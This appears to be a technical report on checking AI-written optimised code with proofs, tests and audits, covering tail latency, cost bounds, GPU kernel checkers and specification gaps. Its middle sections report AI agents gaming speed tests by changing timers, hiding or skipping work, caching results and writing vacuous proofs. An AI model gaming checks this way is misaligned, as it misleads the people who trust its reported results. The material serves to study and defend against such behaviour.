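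An average can also hide a few very slow requests. Suppose a server handles 100 requests one after another, each in 10 milliseconds, or 1,000 in total. A new version handles 95 of them in 5 milliseconds each and the other five in 60 each. The total falls to 775 milliseconds, a speedup of 1.29, but one request in twenty takes six times as long. Engineers call the delay of the slowest requests tail latency and often track it with the 99th percentile, the time within which 99% of requests finish. In this example, the 99th percentile rises from 10 milliseconds to 60.

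Taking the median of several runs filters out occasional slow ones, which is useful if another program caused them. But if the measured program itself pauses now and then, for example to free memory, the median can hide part of its behaviour.

One solution is to set limits on memory and tail latency and then look for the fastest program within them:

**minimise T(f′, B) subject to π : f = f′, M(f′, B) ≤ m and L(f′, B) ≤ l**

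As before, T is the running time and π is the proof of equality. M is the peak memory, L is the 99th percentile of the delay, and m and l are their limits. The proof establishes only the first condition, so the harness has to measure the other two. Measuring the 99th percentile takes many requests because it depends on the slowest 1%.

### What a proof about speed can add

A proof can also cover the number of steps a program takes, as in the calf framework of Niu and colleagues. Ye and colleagues point to CSLib, a computer science library for Lean that offers something similar. Given a cost model, which assigns a cost to each operation, the agent can prove one theorem about the program's result and another about its cost.

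Such a bound holds for every input size and doesn't change between runs. In IDS, a list did better than a balanced tree in a benchmark with only 50 keys. The agent could have seen from a bound that the result might reverse with more keys.

The constants that such bounds leave out can still decide which program is faster. Suppose one sorting program takes 2n² nanoseconds for n items and another takes 100 × n × log₂ n:

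| Number of items | 2n² | 100 × n × log₂ n |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.005 ms | 0.028 ms |
| 440 | 0.39 ms | 0.39 ms |
| 10,000 | 200 ms | 13 ms |

The second program has the better bound, but it takes more than five times as long on 50 items. If a program only sorts short lists, the constants 2 and 100 matter more than the growth rate.

A more detailed cost model can include these constants, but it still has to predict how real hardware behaves. Two programs with the same number of comparisons can take different times if one keeps its data close together in memory and the other doesn't. Ye and colleagues suggest giving each replacement both a proved bound and a measured speedup. Comparing the bounds with the speedups across many programs would show which cost models are useful in practice. The agent could then use the bounds to rule out programs whose step counts grow too fast with input size,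 and time the rest.

Cost models can also estimate how much improvement is still possible. Lin and colleagues count the arithmetic operations a GPU task needs and the bytes it must move, then divide each by the hardware's maximum rate:

**shortest possible time = max(operations / operations per second, bytes / bytes per second)**

For one task in Lin and colleagues' benchmark, the estimated minimum runtime is 0.06 milliseconds. An agent whose program takes 0.07 milliseconds has little left to gain and could reasonably stop, while a program that takes 0.6 milliseconds could still be made up to ten times as fast. These limits are calculations, not machine-checked proofs, and they use only the sizes of the inputs, so they can miss shortcuts that depend on the values. If a program appears to run faster than its limit, Lin and colleagues check both the estimate and the program, since either could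 be wrong.

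## What can still go wrong when a program has passed its check?

A program that seems to run faster than the hardware allows may have skipped part of its work. Skipping work is an easy way to make a program fast, and if the checker doesn't detect the omission, the program passes and is scored as fast. This is a form of reward hacking, which means raising a score without doing what the score was meant to measure.

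Selection alone can favour wrong programs, even if the agent doesn't intend it. Suppose 5% of accepted programs are wrong, and these are always the fastest because they do less work. A harness that keeps the first accepted program returns a wrong one 5% of the time. With the same checker, a harness that collects 20 accepted programs and keeps the fastest returns a wrong one 64% of the time (1 − 0.95²⁰). If the agent also sees the timings, it may build on the wrong programs and produce more of them.

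### Cheating on speed tests

Lin and colleagues recorded how often agents did this while speeding up GPU kernels for SOL-ExecBench. Automatic checks, together with a language model that read the code, flagged 589 submissions, or 14.5% of the total:

| What the program did | Submissions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Calculated with less precision than the task required | 259 | 6.4% |
| Changed the code that measures time | 134 | 3.3% |
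| Ran work where the timer didn't record it | 100 | 2.5% |
| Returned a stored result instead of calculating it | 67 | 1.6% |

The remaining, rarer types include changing the timer, which affects only the reported speed, and lowering precision, which does make a program faster. Lin and colleagues allow lower precision when the results stay within tight limits, so it can be cheating in one task and a good optimisation in another. They also ran their agents on every proposed task before publishing the benchmark, and removed tasks where an ambiguous definition allowed a large speedup without a better program.

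Test data can also make shortcuts possible. *Omokage* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 language models on turning 30 ordinary C programs into GPU code. One task was finding the shortest route between every pair of points in a network. The random test networks had so many connections of length zero that every shortest route had length zero. Programs from four models exploited this and ran at 24 to 78 times the estimated hardware limit for the original algorithm.

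Another task was to solve a system of equations. Its description stated that the numbers on the diagonal of each matrix would be large. This allows a faster method that can fail on other matrices, and five models used it. Zhang and colleagues counted both cases as reward hacking, replaced the data with measured internet delays and general matrices, and ran all the agents again. The second case is debatable because the models relied on a property stated in the task description. Their programs may well have met a specification that didn't describe what the researchers wanted.

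Zhang and colleagues then looked for bugs in programs that had passed the tests. A language model read the code and reported 77 suspected bugs in 67 programs. A separate agent ran those programs and reproduced 56 of the bugs. The researchers failed 28 programs, half for wrong results and half for crashes, hangs and similar faults. One program by Claude Opus 5.5 hung on its 2.5-millionth call, which few tests would reach. The researchers kept another 25 programs because their bugs needed unusual conditions or left the results correct. Since the 67 programs include only those with a suspected bug, these figures measure how reliable the reviewing model was and can't be used to estimate how common bugs are.

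### Where the 39.5% figure comes from

Ye and colleagues support their case for proofs with an audit that found correctness failures in 39.5% of the GPU kernels that an optimisation harness had accepted. The audit, reported in *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (Shah and Shrestha, 2026), covered 2,638 kernels from a public collection, each written by a language model to replace a PyTorch operation. The collection does not record correctness separately, so Shah and Shrestha treated a recorded speedup as a sign that the harness had accepted the kernel.

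The audit applied ten kinds of test, such as changing the input size, repeating the same run and feeding in unusual numbers. Of the 2,638 kernels, 1,043 (39.5%) failed in ways unrelated to rounding.

Most of these failures involve the handling of infinities and NaN ("not a number"), the marker computers use for undefined results such as 0 divided by 0. Shah and Shrestha put NaNs and infinities into the inputs and checked whether they came out in the same places as in PyTorch. Of the 1,043 failing kernels, 868 failed this test, typically by returning an ordinary number instead. Without the test, 229 kernels fail, or 8.7%.

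There are reasonable arguments for and against quoting a figure that includes the NaN test. A NaN often means that a model's training has gone wrong, so a kernel that hides it can let the error spread unnoticed. Each kernel was also supposed to be an exact replacement for one PyTorch operation. But someone who only passes in ordinary numbers would never notice the difference. A separate problem with the 8.7% figure is that it leaves out most kernels that return slightly wrong numbers, because judging those requires a tolerance. With such kernels included, 62.1% of the collection failed at least one test, or 42.9% without the NaN test.

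The audit is fairly reliable. Seven kernels that the researchers wrote passed every applicable test. The audit rejected 1,487 kernels that the standard test for such kernels accepted, and accepted only 14 that the standard test rejected. The researchers examined 31 of the disputed kernels by hand and found that 16 were clearly broken, 8 passed or failed depending on the tolerance, and 7 were outside the audit's scope. In a second collection, of 213 kernels, the comparable failure rate was 20.2%, mostly because kernels worked for only one input size.

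The audit has no comparison group of kernels written without the aim of speed, so it doesn't show that pursuing speed caused these failures. The connection is clear, though, in one matrix multiplication kernel that stores every result in the same piece of memory, so a second call overwrites the result of the first. Shah and Shrestha attribute its recorded speedup of 4.04 to this defect.

### Why the standard test misses so much

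The standard test for a GPU kernel runs it on a few random inputs of one size and accepts results that are close enough to the reference. In *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, Sarkar (2026) planted typical mistakes in nine kernels, and this kind of test accepted all nine. Testing many sizes with stricter tolerances caught all nine and rejected none of 15 correct kernels. Because Sarkar wrote the mistakes, the experiment can't show how often models make them.

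One of the mistakes is in softmax, which turns a row of numbers into probabilities by raising e to each number and dividing each result by the total. GPU kernels process rows in blocks, and if a row doesn't fill its block, the kernel must ignore the empty places. The faulty kernel treats them as zeros. Suppose a row contains three zeros and the block has room for four. Since e⁰ = 1, each probability should be 1/3, but the kernel counts a fourth zero and returns 1/4. A row of four fills the block, so the answer is right. In Sarkar's tests, the fault appeared with rows of 3 but not with rows of 256. Other mistakes, such as a wrong constant, affect every size, and catching them takes a stricter tolerance rather than different sizes.

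The right tolerance isn't obvious. Veit (2026), in *Kernel Contracts*, notes that two kernels advertised as supporting 8-bit numbers can give noticeably different results, because one may keep its running totals in 16 bits and the other in 32. Veit therefore proposes a written contract for each kernel, covering its permitted inputs, the reference for the right answer, the tolerance and the test procedure. The tolerance should follow from the number format, the operation and the accuracy that users need. Setting it to the error of an existing kernel would be circular, because that kernel would then pass by definition.

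Each contract should also come with a kernel that is known to be wrong but passes basic tests. If the contract's own test accepts that kernel, the test is too weak. Shah and Shrestha built their audit on Veit's categories, and it rejected all 19 deliberately broken kernels they tried it on.

### How good are the checkers?

*KernelAudit* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) compared six existing checkers for GPU kernels with its own stricter audit. The audit covered 716 kernels and reached a verdict on 569. It checked whether the results were right, whether the kernel did the main calculation itself if the task required that, and whether the measured time included all the work. Among the kernels that a checker had accepted and the audit reached a verdict on, between 51.7% and 66.9% failed the audit, depending on the checker.

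In the two largest collections, only 4.0 to 10.1% of the accepted kernels gave wrong results, but 51.9 to 67.5% used an existing library for the main calculation, which the study's rules forbid. *Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?* (2026) reports a similar pattern. Kimi-K2.6 produced correct code for 23 operations, but only 10 operations spent most of their running time in code written in the requested language. Calling a library may be what a user with a slow program needs, and it is a failure only if the task was to write something new.

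The checkers also made the opposite mistake, rejecting 5.2 to 12.2% of the kernels that passed the audit. The audit found no timing violations, but it missed a test case in which the researchers had deliberately hidden work from the timer.

Li and colleagues also used the audit to try to pick one kernel for each of 232 tasks. Existing checkers yielded a kernel for 40.1 to 90.5% of the tasks, and human reviewers judged that 15.1 to 40.5% of those kernels broke the rules. The audit yielded kernels for 62 tasks (26.7%), of which one or two broke the rules. Only six of the 62 had a confirmed speedup, so the extra safety left few useful kernels.

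In this experiment, choosing the fastest accepted kernel instead of the first slightly lowered the share of tasks with a rule-breaking kernel for all six checkers. This doesn't support the worry that choosing the fastest program makes rule-breaking more common. But each task had only five candidates, many had no usable timing, and calling a library doesn't necessarily make a kernel faster. The result doesn't conflict with the invented example at the start of this section, which assumes many candidates and wrong programs that are always fast.

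Different weaknesses in the tests need different defences, and most defences have a price:

| Weakness | Defence | Price or limit |
|---|---|---|
| The test uses one input size | Test many sizes, including awkward ones | Rejects code for one fixed size, even if the user needs no other |
| The tolerance is too loose | Derive it from the number format and the operation | Takes work for each operation |
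| The data make a shortcut possible | Use data that resemble real use | Realistic data may lack rare cases |
| The program can store results | Use new inputs and memory locations for every timed run | Misses some disguised forms |
| The timer can miss work | Forbid separate streams of GPU work | Rules out some legitimate optimisations |
| The program can change the timer | Compare the timing functions before and after the run | Protects only the functions on the list |

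Lin and colleagues use the last three defences and still have a person review any program that might become a new baseline, because agents occasionally find new ways to cheat.

### True theorems about useless programs

A proof doesn't depend on input sizes or convenient test data. But it establishes only the statement somebody wrote down, and an agent can sometimes satisfy that statement without writing a useful program.

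In IDS, which writes distributed databases along with their proofs, a script audits every finished proof. It checks that the proof has no gaps or added assumptions, that the theorem isn't trivial and that the program has the expected operations. Agarwal and colleagues tested the system with and without this script, in 21 runs each:

| Result | With the audit | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine proof | 20 | 7 |
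| Gaps or added assumptions | 0 | 9 |
| Vacuous proof | 0 | 5 |
| No finished proof | 1 | 0 |

Rocq worked as designed throughout. It accepts openly declared gaps and assumptions, and a vacuous theorem is true but has no useful content. In one run on causal consistency, the agent wrote the guard that decides whether the store applies a write, and made it reject every write. A store that never applies a write can't apply writes in the wrong order, so the theorem was trivial to prove. Such a store might also do well in a speed test. The paper doesn't suggest that the agent was after speed, though, and an easier proof would be reason enough to write such a guard.

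The agents took these shortcuts mostly on difficult tasks. Without the audit, all three proofs for read-your-writes, the simplest specification, were genuine, but none of the nine proofs for monotonic reads and the paper's own two versions of causal consistency were. With the audit, eight of nine runs on the same specifications ended in genuine proofs, so the agents could produce them when shortcuts were no longer accepted.

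Ye and colleagues apply similar rules in Lean. Their checker copies the agent's code into a fresh version of the project, rejects unfinished proofs and new axioms, and confirms that the theorem is about the program that runs. This last step matters because Lean lets programmers attach a separate compiled version to a function without proving that the two agree.

A script can reliably find gaps and new axioms. Vacuous theorems are harder to detect, because whether a theorem is strong enough depends on what the user wanted. Ordinary tests help, since saving one value and reading it back would have exposed the store that refuses all writes.

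### When the specification leaves something out

Suppose a sorting specification requires the output to be in order but not to contain the same items as the input. A program that returns an empty list satisfies this specification, has a very short proof and is faster than any real sort, so a search for the fastest verified program would select it. Ye and colleagues compare incomplete specifications to weak tests, since both let an agent drop behaviour that the user wanted. If a test suite lacks one case, another case may still catch the dropped behaviour, but the proof will not reveal a missing requirement.

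Omissions from a specification are harder to spot in larger systems. The IDS specifications leave out logging, for example, so an agent could drop it to save time and still have a valid proof. Writing the six new specifications took an expert a few days, and Agarwal and colleagues consider specification writing the largest remaining problem.

Using an existing program as the specification, as Ye and colleagues do, avoids much of this problem, because nobody has to list the requirements and risk forgetting one. People can also run the original to see what it does, which is harder with a page of axioms. This is a convincing answer for functions that only calculate a result, but it has several limits.

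A replacement proved equal to the original has the same bugs, so it is correct only if the original is. If the original returns the wrong answer for an empty list, the replacement must return the same wrong answer, and Lean will reject a version that fixes it. Users may even want this if other programs have come to depend on the bug.

When a program has been translated into Lean, the theorem compares the faster version with the translation rather than the original program. Across the 40 programs that Ye and colleagues translated into Lean, the translations passed 87.7% of the tests that the original programs passed. For the file archiver 7zip, the figure was 62.7%. A faster version proved equal to the translation would lack the same behaviour that the translation lacks.

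The method also excludes actions whose behaviour Lean doesn't define, such as reading files or using a network. A program would run faster if it skipped saving its results to disk, but a theorem about return values wouldn't cover the difference. Ye and colleagues suggest treating programs that perform such actions as functions from the replies they receive to the requests they send. The proof could then require both versions to send the same requests. They haven't yet tested this.

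### Rounding

Exact equality can also be too strict, especially for decimal numbers. Computers round after each step, so the order of a sum matters. In the usual 64-bit format, (1 + 10¹⁶) − 10¹⁶ gives 0, because the 1 is lost in rounding, while 1 + (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) gives 1. Many fast programs add numbers in a different order from the original, so they won't match its output exactly on every input.

A proof could instead allow a small difference:

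**|f(x) − f′(x)| ≤ ε, for every input x**

The agent's program can then be wrong by up to ε. If every correct result is smaller than 0.01 and ε is also 0.01, a program that always returns zero satisfies the condition. Ye and colleagues recommend basing any such relaxation on what the rest of the program can observe. A relative limit below 100% would rule out the program that returns zero, because the allowed error would shrink with the size of the result.

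### Compilers and runtimes

A verified program still depends on its compiler and runtime. Agarwal and colleagues trust Rocq's translation into OCaml, the OCaml compiler, and the software that connects the machines. A bug in any of these could make a verified store lose data.

A verified compiler, such as CompCert for C, removes part of the risk of compiler errors because it comes with a proof that its translation preserves behaviour. CryptOpt instead checks the final machine code, so a compiler can't introduce an error after the proof. Both methods still depend on the processor working as described.

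### Faster code that leaks secrets

Two programs can return the same results on all inputs and still differ in safety. Suppose a program compares a 16-byte password with a guess. The safe version always compares all 16 bytes, while a faster version stops at the first difference, so its running time can reveal how many leading bytes of the guess are correct. The faster version could still be proved equivalent to the safe one, and it would rank higher in a speed test.

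But the faster version takes slightly longer when more of the first bytes of a guess are right. An attacker who can measure this precisely enough can find the bytes one at a time, in at most 16 × 256 = 4,096 guesses, instead of searching through 256¹⁶ possible passwords.

Preventing this requires a separate condition. Let *trace* be the sequence of instructions and memory addresses that a program uses, *p* the public input, and *s₁* and *s₂* any two secrets:

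**trace(p, s₁) = trace(p, s₂)**

The condition compares two runs of the same program, so it doesn't follow from any statement about results alone. It also conflicts with some optimisations that help elsewhere. For example, a guarded replacement, which runs a fast function on suitable inputs and the original on the rest, would reveal something about a secret if the guard depended on that secret.

CryptOpt is less exposed to this problem because it only rearranges or swaps instructions in code without loops, so it can't add an early exit. An agent that is free to write any program could add one, so its programs would need a check for this problem in addition to the proof of equality.

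### Who will maintain the faster program?

Fast programs are often longer and harder to follow, though there is little direct evidence on what problems this causes. In the *Omokage* experiments, programs that used a new algorithm were about 1.8 times as long as the same model's other programs. Some models replaced hundreds of simulated time steps with a single calculation, which is valid only because of a mathematical property that may not be obvious from the code. Zhang and colleagues leave open the question of how people will understand such algorithms.

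Proofs need maintenance too, and in IDS they were many times longer than the programs. People can trust a proof without reading it, but someone has to update it when the program or its specification changes. Ye and colleagues point out that the surrounding code can change after an agent has proved a replacement correct. Whether agents can then repair the old proof with reasonable effort is still unknown.

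Keeping the original program next to its replacement should help, because a programmer can read the simple version to learn what the code does, and the proof guarantees that the fast one does the same. If someone later changes only one of them in a way that affects the results, the proof will fail. With tests alone, the difference could go unnoticed.
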